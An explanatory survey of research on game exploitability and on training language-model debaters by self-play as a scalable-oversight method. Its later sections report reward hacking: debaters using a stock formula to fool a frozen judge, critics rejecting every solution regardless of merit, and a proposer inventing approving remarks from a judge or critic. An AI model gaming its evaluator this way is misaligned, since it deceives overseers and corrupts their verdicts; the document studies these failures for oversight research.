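The shares are based on an estimate that KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train. Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681, which would reduce the last share to about 10 per cent.

Tseng and colleagues use the curve to define *training-compute robustness*, the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins a chosen share of games against a target without using more compute per move than the target does. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, since a better method might need less. Repeating the target's own training would produce an equal that wins half its games, so reaching 50 per cent never requires more compute than training the target did. Someone who already has the target's weights can copy them and reach 50 per cent without any training. A developer who starts an exploiter from a copy should therefore count only the win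 rate it gains above 50 per cent.

The defences did make attacks take more compute. The extra training against the May 2023 version took 1,155 GPU-days and reached a win rate of only 47 per cent, whereas the original exploiter, starting from random weights, had reached 64.6 per cent in 750 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues think that far more adversarial training might eventually make attacks take too much compute to find.

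A flat curve is harder to interpret. The original exploiter's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Its losses had been gradually shrinking before the rise, so plotting the margin as well as the win rate can give some warning. But a curve can also level off because training is stuck. The separately trained exploiter levelled off at 1,401 GPU-days, winning 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence. The ninth-round exploiter, which had 7,337 GPU-days of training, won 59 per cent against the same program with the same amount of search.

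## Seven thousand training runs comparing the methods

In Go, a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues compared training methods on five games small enough for a program to compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes. They hypothesised that ordinary policy-gradient self-play, properly tuned, would match or beat methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation. After 7,000 training runs, none of those methods had outperformed policy-gradient self-play. If the same is true of debate, developers could train debaters without a population and save most of the compute that a population requires.

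### The games and the methods

Four of the games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a three-by-three board where players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom edges and the other the left and right. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again in the classical versions ("phantom tic-tac-toe" and "dark Hex") and loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions. The fifth is liar's dice, in which players bid on the total of hidden dice.

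Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. Leduc poker, on which most earlier papers reported exploitability, has 936. An agent in Leduc keeps seeing the same few situations and has to learn precise probabilities for them, whereas in a large game, as in debate, it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

Rudolph and colleagues tested seven methods:

- neural fictitious self-play and the original PSRO;
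- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks how much better each alternative action would have done at every decision point;
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program;
- three policy-gradient methods, namely PPO (a standard algorithm that is also common in language-model training), its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent.

They first tried 50 settings of each method on each game, with three random seeds per setting. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that a setting could not look good just because its first runs were lucky. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used a network of the same size. The whole comparison took over 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 per run.

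### What the runs found

The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. In direct matches, the policy-gradient methods beat or matched all the others.

In each of the four board games, half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, where 1 is the worst possible. Training each best response for longer made the results worse, probably because it left time for fewer rounds. In a separate check, magnetic mirror descent ended at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. That check used a trained opponent to estimate exploitability, so the true values may be higher.

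Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact versions of some algorithms, which store a probability for every situation and need no neural network. The table shows exploitability after 512 rounds of fictitious play and of discounted regret minimisation, a fast form of the counterfactual method. It also shows the exploitability that the best tenth of PSRO's settings reached or beat.

| Game | PSRO, best tenth of settings | Exact fictitious play | Exact regret minimisation |
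|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.0004 |

Fictitious play was slow in three of the games even with perfect best responses and perfect averaging, so better neural networks alone would not fix it. The exception is dark Hex, where the first player has a winning strategy that needs no randomising. PSRO also found an equilibrium there in some runs. Debate in which both sides see every turn also has an equilibrium without randomising, so these results may understate how well population methods would work for debate, although one small game is weak evidence for that.

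### How fair the comparison was

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have established their hypothesis. They tested one version of each older approach, although dozens exist, and four of their five games are similar. All the methods still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps, so a longer run might change their ranking. They also invite readers to scrutinise their tuning, because they expected the older methods to lose.

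The comparison favored the policy-gradient methods in two ways. First, the search varied most settings between an eighth and eight times a default value, and the policy-gradient default for the bonus that rewards randomness came from earlier work on two of the same games. Neural fictitious self-play started mostly from settings for Leduc poker. Second, the policy-gradient methods trained one network for both players, while neural fictitious self-play and PSRO trained two, so each of their networks had less experience to learn from.

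These advantages could explain a small gap, but they probably don't explain why PSRO was almost maximally exploitable. The finding does not extend to leagues, because none of the seven methods used dedicated exploiters.

The comparison explains why researchers had thought policy gradients fail in such games. The bonus for randomness worked best with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Earlier papers may have tested self-play with too little regularisation, the general name for penalties that keep a policy from becoming too extreme.

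### Why a penalty stops the cycling

Magnetic mirror descent shows most clearly what regularisation does. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, define each update as

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximises E[qₜ(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the expected score, where qₜ(a) is the score of action a against the current opponent. The second penalises distance from a fixed policy ρ, the *magnet*, with strength α. The third penalises distance from the previous policy, so a smaller η means smaller steps. PPO has a counterpart to each term. Its bonus for randomness acts like a magnet that gives every action equal probability, and its clipping limits the size of updates.

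When the actions can be listed, the solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(η qₜ(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

Suppose both players of rock–paper–scissors start by throwing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows the formula applied with η = 0.5, first with no magnet (α = 0) and then with a uniform magnet and α = 0.5.

| Updates | No magnet: rock, paper, scissors (%) | Exploitability | With magnet: rock, paper, scissors (%) | Exploitability |
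|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 36, 47, 17 | 0.18 | 34, 38, 28 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 16, 52, 32 | 0.36 | 31, 35, 34 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 16, 23, 60 | 0.37 | 33, 33, 34 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 45, 10, 45 | 0.35 | 34, 33, 33 | 0.004 |

Without the magnet, the players favour rock, then paper, then scissors, and the swings widen, with exploitability peaking at 0.28, then 0.36, then 0.46. The reward pushes the policy around the equilibrium instead of towards it, and each update overshoots slightly. Near the equilibrium, this increases the policy's distance from it by about 4 per cent per update. The magnet pulls the policy straight towards the equilibrium, and the distance then shrinks by about 17 per cent per update.

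Sokota and colleagues prove that the current policy converges without averaging whenever η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff. With each update, their bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of 1 + αη, which is 1.25 here. This is far faster than fictitious play, whose exploitability in the same game falls only as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The proof covers one-shot games, and sequential games if the policy is written in a special form that neural networks do not use. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, came closer to practice by proving convergence for a policy-gradient method that learns from sampled games. But they guarantee only that at least one policy during training comes close to the regularised equilibrium. It need not be the last, so a developer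 would still need some way to identify it. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, have since added to this theory.

### Reaching the real equilibrium

The method converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, in which players are also penalised for moving away from the magnet. In the table, this matches the true equilibrium only because the magnet is also equal thirds. If the magnet instead plays rock half the time, with α still at 0.5, the players settle at 40 per cent rock, 36 per cent paper and 24 per cent scissors. Exploitability stays at 0.17 however long they train.

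Weakening the magnet to an α of 0.1 lowers the final exploitability to about 0.03. But the theorem then allows η to be at most 0.1, and the error bound shrinks by only 1 per cent per update instead of 20. It therefore makes sense to *anneal* the penalty, starting with a strong magnet and large steps and gradually reducing both.

The other remedy is to move the magnet. If the 40–36–24 mixture becomes the new magnet and the players train again with α at 0.5, exploitability falls to about 0.08, and repeated resets bring the policy to equal thirds. R-NaD works this way, and its idealised form provably reaches a true equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues found experimentally that magnetic mirror descent also approaches equilibrium with either remedy, but Holeček and Lisý (2026) write in *NashDreamer* that they know of no proof for either.

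### Stratego, twice

Stratego tests the idea at a much larger scale. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights one of their own, so strong play requires bluffing and randomising. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program trained with R-NaD without human games, search or a population of past opponents. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third there.

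Their network gave every legal move some probability, even terrible ones. An opponent could make harmless moves and wait for a blunder, so the researchers removed moves with a probability below about 3 per cent. A language model that samples its words has a similar weakness, since a long debate gives it more chances to make a rare mistake that a critic could exploit.

The Gravon result was weaker evidence than it looked. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left the site and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

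Their own program, Ataraxos, trains by self-play with annealed penalties. Before each move, it runs a search that applies one more update of magnetic mirror descent. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned more for each win or draw. These conditions test exploitability better than anonymous matches do, but this was one person's attempt over 20 games, and KataGo's users had missed its weaknesses for years.

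| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

A fast simulator accounts for part of the saving, but Ataraxos also needed only a thirtieth as many games. The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too slowly, but when they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. A debate developer who watched only the early win rates would probably choose the faster schedule.

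The penalty for leaving the previous policy also mattered during search. Search with both penalties raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but without the penalty for leaving the previous policy, the rating dropped to 1,733. The search had overfitted to its own network, which it used to simulate the opponent. A debater that chooses its arguments by simulating replies from a copy of itself could overfit in the same way.

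Ataraxos can also be roughly compared with PSRO on Barrage Stratego, the eight-piece version of the game. *Pipeline PSRO* had beaten existing programs that, according to Perolat and colleagues, could not beat intermediate human players. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked humans. The two projects used different hardware and were five years apart, so the training method may explain only part of the difference in results.

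Simple self-play has also succeeded outside Stratego. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy gradients on four GPUs for seven days. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Sokota and colleagues found that such an average did as well or better in Ataraxos and varied less between runs. A debate developer could average weights in the same way with almost no extra compute.

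### Does it carry over to language models?

Language-model training often already includes all three parts of the update, with the reference model as the magnet. Munos and colleagues make the connection explicit in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, where two models compete to give the preferred answer. Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a mixture of itself and the reference model. They prove that, in an idealised version, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game. Wang, Ma and colleagues apply the moving magnet to the same problem by periodically replacing the reference model with the latest solution.

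These preference games are simpler than debate because neither model has to answer the other's arguments. A language model's KL penalty also differs from the magnet in a board game in three ways.

A penalty coefficient taken from a board game may be a poor guide for debate, because the right value depends on how rare good arguments are in the reference model. At the regularised equilibrium, the penalty limits how far training can raise the odds of one kind of text over another. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the coefficient is α, the odds can rise by a factor of at most e^(2/α). Suppose the reference model produces a certain sound rebuttal in one debate out of a thousand, and the rebuttal always wins while everything else loses. With α at 0.5, the factor is about 55, and the trained model uses the rebuttal only 5 per cent of the time. With α at 0.1, the factor is about 500 million,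 and the model uses it almost always.

The second difference is the reference. A uniform magnet favours no option, but applied to word-pieces, it would pull a debater towards gibberish. A pretrained model keeps the text readable, but if it tends to defend plausible falsehoods, a fixed penalty will preserve some of that tendency, just as the rock-heavy magnet kept players throwing too much rock.

Third, debaters have far more possible actions than game-playing programs and far less practice. The board games in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison offer at most nine moves at a time, while a language model chooses each of the hundreds of tokens in a speech from tens of thousands of options. Ataraxos played 163 million games, over a thousand times the 100,000 debates assumed earlier for one training run. Pretraining makes up for some of this, but nobody has measured how much.

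In Stratego the rules decide who wins, so the unregularised equilibrium is the right target, and weakening the KL penalty or moving the magnet brings play closer to it. In debate a judge decides, and that equilibrium may include arguments that fool the judge. The penalty helps keep debaters away from such arguments, so a developer who anneals it to zero could make the debaters less exploitable but the winning answers less accurate. It is safer to check accuracy on questions with known answers after each reduction in the penalty, and to stop reducing it when accuracy begins to fall.

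## First debaters trained by self-play, 2023 to early 2026

Three projects between 2023 and early 2026 trained the first language-model debaters by self-play, which had worked well in small board games and Stratego. None used exploiters, payoff tables or any other part of a league or PSRO. In the first project, more skilful debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. In the second, the judge's accuracy rose by a few percentage points as the debaters became more skilful. In the third, proposers learned to give more correct answers, while critics learned to talk the judge out of accepting those answers.

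### A debater and a judge trained together

Ansh Radhakrishnan reported the first project in a 2023 update on debate research at Anthropic. It used questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Chen and colleagues also used, with each question cut down to two possible answers. A debater built from Claude 2 read the passage and wrote one argument for each answer. The judge, also built from Claude 2, read both arguments but not the passage. A program checked the debater's quotations against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched.

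The debaters gave simultaneous opening statements, so neither responded to the other. Radhakrishnan settled for this format because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents or lost coherence over several rounds.

The debater was trained with PPO on both of its arguments. The reward for each argument was the log of the odds that the judge gave to its side, which made the debate zero-sum. The first runs added a score from a preference model, which rates text for general quality, but later runs gave similar results without it.

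Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, as intended. But in the first experiments the judge was fixed, and the debater found a formula that worked on it. When arguing for the wrong answer, it always began by granting that the right answer might look correct at first glance, then said that a closer look favoured its own. The problem went away once Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debater, using the correct answers.

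That remedy has two problems. The judge's verdicts are the payoffs, so every update to the judge gives the debaters a slightly different game with a different equilibrium. The convergence theorems for self-play and fictitious play assume that the payoffs stay fixed. The remedy also needs correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to handle. Radhakrishnan planned to train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task, but this needed more tasks than the project had.

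On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 training steps. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. These figures average over the same weak and strong debaters at every step, so the gain came from training the judge. For a given judge, accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' skill. Radhakrishnan suspected that Claude 2 was not capable enough for the relation to appear. That may be right, but the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a defect in the protocol.

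### Turning self-play into preference pairs

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find that relation. They used harder QuALITY questions and again hid the story from the judge. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, then each wrote a second and final speech after reading the other's opening.

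The experimenters assigned the sides, so training could change how well the debaters argued but not which answers they defended. The experiment can therefore show whether a judge learns more from watching better debaters, but not whether debate makes a model more honest. Irving and colleagues' rules differ in that no debater has to defend a falsehood.

The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, adapted to read long texts. Like AlphaStar, it was first trained by imitation, using 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged. Without fine-tuning, it gave overconfident probabilities and, when shown only one side's arguments, agreed with that side 72 per cent of the time.

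Self-play then produced pairs of alternative speeches for the debater to learn from. In each practice debate, one side, the target, wrote two versions of its opening speech, while the opponent, a copy of the same model, wrote one. The debate then split into two branches, one for each version. In each branch, the target wrote two versions of its closing speech and the opponent wrote one, which made four finished transcripts for the judge to score. A closing speech's score was the judge's confidence in the target's side at the end of that transcript, and an opening speech's score was the average over the two transcripts that followed from it. Each debate thus yielded three pairs of speeches, with both speeches in a pair written for the same side at the same point in the debate.

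To learn from the pairs, Arnesen and colleagues modified *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the better of two responses relative to the worse one. It is easier to run than full reinforcement learning because it works on a fixed set of examples. Write r₀ and r₁ for the scores of two speeches y₀ and y₁, π for the model in training, π_ref for a reference model, and σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The modified method trains the second of these quantities to match the first:

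target preference = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁))

model's preference = σ(β[log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

Here γ, set to 7, controls how much a difference in score matters, and β, set to 0.5, is the strength of the KL penalty. A small extra term directly raises the probability of the better speech. If one speech leaves the judge 80 per cent confident in the debater's side and another leaves it 60 per cent confident, the target preference is σ(1.4), or about 80 per cent. Ordinary DPO uses only which speech scored higher, so it would treat this pair the same as one with scores of 90 and 10 per cent.

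If training matches the target and we ignore the extra term, the odds of the better speech over the worse rise by a factor of e^(7 × 0.2/0.5), or about 16, relative to the reference model. A reward with a KL penalty of strength 0.5/7, or about 0.07, would give the same result. So the reference model acts as a magnet here too, though a fairly weak one.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the judge's confidence as the score. Models trained that way won 41 per cent of debates against models trained on the confidence itself. In theory, the logarithm also gives both debaters an interest in keeping the judge undecided. The judge's confidences in the two sides always add up to 1, so they define a constant-sum game, but their logarithms do not. With the logarithm, both debaters would score higher on average with a judge who always ended at 50 per cent than with one equally likely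 to end at 90 or at 10.

### Two rounds, two opponents

The procedure ran for two rounds. In the first, the imitation model debated copies of itself on 1,252 questions, which produced 7,512 pairs, and training on these pairs with DPO produced a new debater. In the second, the new debater played copies of itself, which produced another 7,512 pairs. The researchers then pooled both sets and trained on them, starting again from the imitation model.

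The final debater therefore learned from debates half against the imitation model and half against the first-round debater. This looks much like fictitious play, which also responds to all past opponents equally. But fictitious play needs a best response, and DPO only compares speeches that earlier models generated, so a winning argument that neither model produced could not appear in the data.

Two rounds are also very few. Even in rock–paper–scissors, fictitious play is still far from equilibrium after two rounds, though debate may well converge faster. The final debater won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the imitation model, which rules out the simplest cycle, in which the third policy loses to the first. But every opponent in the tournament came from the same line of training, and nobody trained a new debater to beat the final one, so its exploitability is unknown.

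### Where the gain in accuracy came from

Judges of the final debater were 4 percentage points more accurate than judges of the imitation model, with a p-value below one in a million. The p-value was presumably calculated from the many checkpoints and debates in the study, because a 4-point difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors if each model had debated the 433 test questions once. It makes chance in the testing an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it does not measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

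For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a *consultant*, a model that tries to convince the judge with no opponent. It defends the right answer half the time. This stands in for ordinary training from human feedback, where a model can learn to mislead whoever rates it. They then tested the consultant in three ways:

- In *single consultancy*, the judge hears one consultant.
- In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts.
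- In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants side by side, but neither consultant sees the other's speeches.

The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. "Easy" questions are those on which the imitation model defended the correct answer when it could choose a side, which it did 66 per cent of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
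| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from the judge hearing both sides. Debate beat double consultancy by only 2 points, and differences in how the debaters and consultants were trained may explain part of that gap. Debates with one turn, in which neither side could reply, were as useful to the judge as debates with two. Refutation thus had little effect on the verdicts, so the experiment hardly tested Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

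Training changed how the debaters argued. The final debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the imitation model did, while the consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer and repeated itself more. The extra quotation probably explains much of the gain, because a judge who cannot read the story needs evidence from it. Quoting more would not raise accuracy in this way on a task with nothing hidden, such as checking a proof. Michael acknowledged in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that DeepMind had tested debate on tasks without a hidden text and found no benefit. He added that making a supervisor more accurate is still some way from the real aim of training a model to be more truthful.

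The best evidence that the debaters were not merely exploiting their judge comes from a test with a second judge. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, judge the same models. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Debaters had apparently learned something that convinces judges more generally, while consultants had learned what works on one particular judge. The test takes little extra work and seems worth copying, although it would miss any weakness the two judges share, and both came from OpenAI.

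### Letting the proposer choose the answer

In early 2026, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained debaters on questions where the proposer works out its own answer. The project was part of that winter's fellowship round at MATS (2026), an AI safety research programme. Training could now change the model's answers, so Wells and colleagues measured the accuracy of both the verdicts and the proposals, which are what a developer would use.

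The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. In the two-turn protocol, a proposer gives a solution, a critic responds, and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn protocol adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or Qwen itself, and was not trained.

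Training used online reinforcement learning, with fresh debates after every update, so each side always faced a current opponent. Wells and colleagues compared debate with two single-player methods. In consultancy, the judge evaluates the proposer without a critic. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a check against the known answer replaces the judge. They expected consultancy to perform worst and RLVR best, with debate in between.

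### A separate average for each role

A policy gradient method compares each reward with a baseline, which the trainer has to choose. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and used the average reward of the eight proposers as the baseline for each proposer, and the average reward of the eight critics as the baseline for each critic. The difference between a reward and its baseline is called the *advantage*.

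Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the judge accepts two of the eight proposals. Proposers then average 0.25 and critics 0.75. An accepted proposal has an advantage of 0.75 and a rejected one −0.25. Most critics win, but a winning critic has an advantage of only 0.25.

If the trainer instead averaged all sixteen rewards together, the average would always be 0.5, because one debater's win is the other's loss. Subtracting it would not adjust for how hard the question was for either side. The updates would still point in the right direction on average, but they would be noisier. When one role wins nine debates in ten, the mean squared advantage is 0.25 with a pooled average and 0.09 with separate ones. Separate averages therefore matter most when games are lopsided, as these became. Wells and colleagues say that separating the averages seemed to help in small tests.

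### Better proposals and worse verdicts

Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With Llama as judge, the final accuracy of both debate protocols fell between that of consultancy and that of RLVR, as predicted. With Qwen as judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, probably because Qwen could already classify solutions to these problems almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add.

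In the four-turn protocol with Llama as judge, by contrast, the share of correct verdicts fell steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with Qwen as judge, but more slowly and less severely.

The transcripts show that the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emphatic language, as incomplete or as failing to meet the standard of a proof, whether or not anything was wrong. In the four-turn protocol, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

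Proposals were able to keep improving under a judge like this because the proposer only needs correct solutions to earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose half of the proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 10 per cent of the correct ones and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. The average reward is only 0.06, but training still favours correct proposals. However, about six in ten groups of eight would contain no accepted proposal, and the proposer would learn nothing from those groups. If the critic went on to get every proposal rejected, the proposer would stop improving altogether. Longer training might therefore have ended the rise in accuracy, so the rise does not show that judge hacking is harmless.

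Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic is rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, not for being honest, and it has the last word. Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits Kovařík and Carey's proof that speaking second is never a disadvantage in their model. But both protocols have both features, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes. The proposed repairs are to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. Testing them would help to separate the two effects. Wells and colleagues are not sure whether such repairs would produce a robust protocol or only subtler failures.

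The frozen judge is surely part of the cause too. A critic that calls every solution wrong gives no information about any of them, and a judge that kept training would learn to ignore it, much as Anthropic's judge stopped rewarding a stock opening once it trained alongside the debater. Training against past opponents as well would not be enough, because debaters trained with fictitious play or PSRO also learn whatever fools the judge.

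Wells and colleagues stress that their results are preliminary. The curves come from one random seed and one dataset. The researchers worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and were to some extent aiming for a positive result. They also did not compare the trained critic with a fixed one. This comparison matters because Arcadia Alignment, a research group that simulated training by selecting the best of many samples, found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic.

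A further doubt is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems in the dataset, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word-pieces. Some of the improvement may then have come from learning to fit a solution into the limit, which would be little evidence that debate can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

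### What a training run cost

Wells and colleagues published an estimate of their costs for the four-turn protocol. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. Each debater reasons in private before its first turn, so a debate contains four turns and two private texts, each up to 768 tokens long.

| Debaters' tokens | Per debate | Per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
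|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 10,000 | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Generated | 4,500 | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Used to update the weights | 8,000 | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

They round the total to about $2.50 a step, or $250 for a 100-step run of 51,200 debates, which is about half a cent per debate. The breakdown has no entry for the judge, but an 8-billion-parameter model that reads each transcript once would add little. Comparing four set-ups with three seeds each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

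At these prices, a test of exploitability would also have been affordable, but none was run. Training a fresh critic against the frozen proposer for another 100 steps would cost at most $250, as would training a fresh proposer against the frozen critic. Someone would still have to read the transcripts, since a new critic might win just by being even harsher.

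## Google DeepMind's debate training and the value of a trained critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported debate training with a more capable model and harder problems than the earlier projects had used. They found that the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. They also concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, although Arcadia Alignment had found no measurable benefit from improving the critic. If a fixed critic is good enough, developers can train the proposer alone, without self-play or a population.

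### One model in two roles

A single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic, and a prompt assigned its role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, and the researchers held out half of them for testing. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

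The proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If r is the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so if the proposer gets six of the eight votes, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy. The two rewards add up to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

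Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of single-player training. The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a standard method, in which the same judge read the solution without any critique. The other was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses the known answers.

Because the judge rules only on the final answer, a critic that finds a faulty step has not shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may then have to work out the answer independently, which is harder than checking one step. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

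### Training one turn at a time

The researchers trained each turn with a method they call *prefix-then-diverge*. For each problem, the training program

1. picks one turn of the debate at random,
2. generates the turns before it once,
3. samples several alternative versions of the chosen turn, and
4. continues each version to a verdict, generating any later turns once.

Only the alternatives from step 3 update the weights.

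Suppose the program picks the critique and samples four critiques of the same solution, which earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.3, so the last critique scored 0.5 above average for that solution. In the MATS project, each of the eight critics in a group faced a different solution, so a critic could beat the average simply because its opponent had made a mistake. Prefix-then-diverge removes that source of noise, but another remains when the program picks the solution. Each alternative solution then gets only one critique, and a sound solution may happen to get an unusually persuasive one.

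About half of each batch trained the proposer, and the rest trained the critic. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. For both reasons, debate took more steps than the baseline to reach its best accuracy. Using one network for both roles saves memory, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

### What the critic changed

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
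|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

Debate's accuracy peaked at 2.1 points above the baseline, closing about 45 per cent of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and RLVR. Its accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop training.

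The researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two are unrelated. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily while the proposer's reward rose. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

The baseline proposer had learned to impersonate the other participants, adding remarks in which the judge or an imaginary critic approved of the solution. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the task is to count the typing orders still possible after lunch. The proposer answers 128 and adds "Bob can't find flaws", although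 Bob, the critic, did not take part in this kind of training. The judge accepts the answer, but the correct number is 704, because the ninth letter may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

In debate, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which persuaded the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because the reward always favoured an attack.

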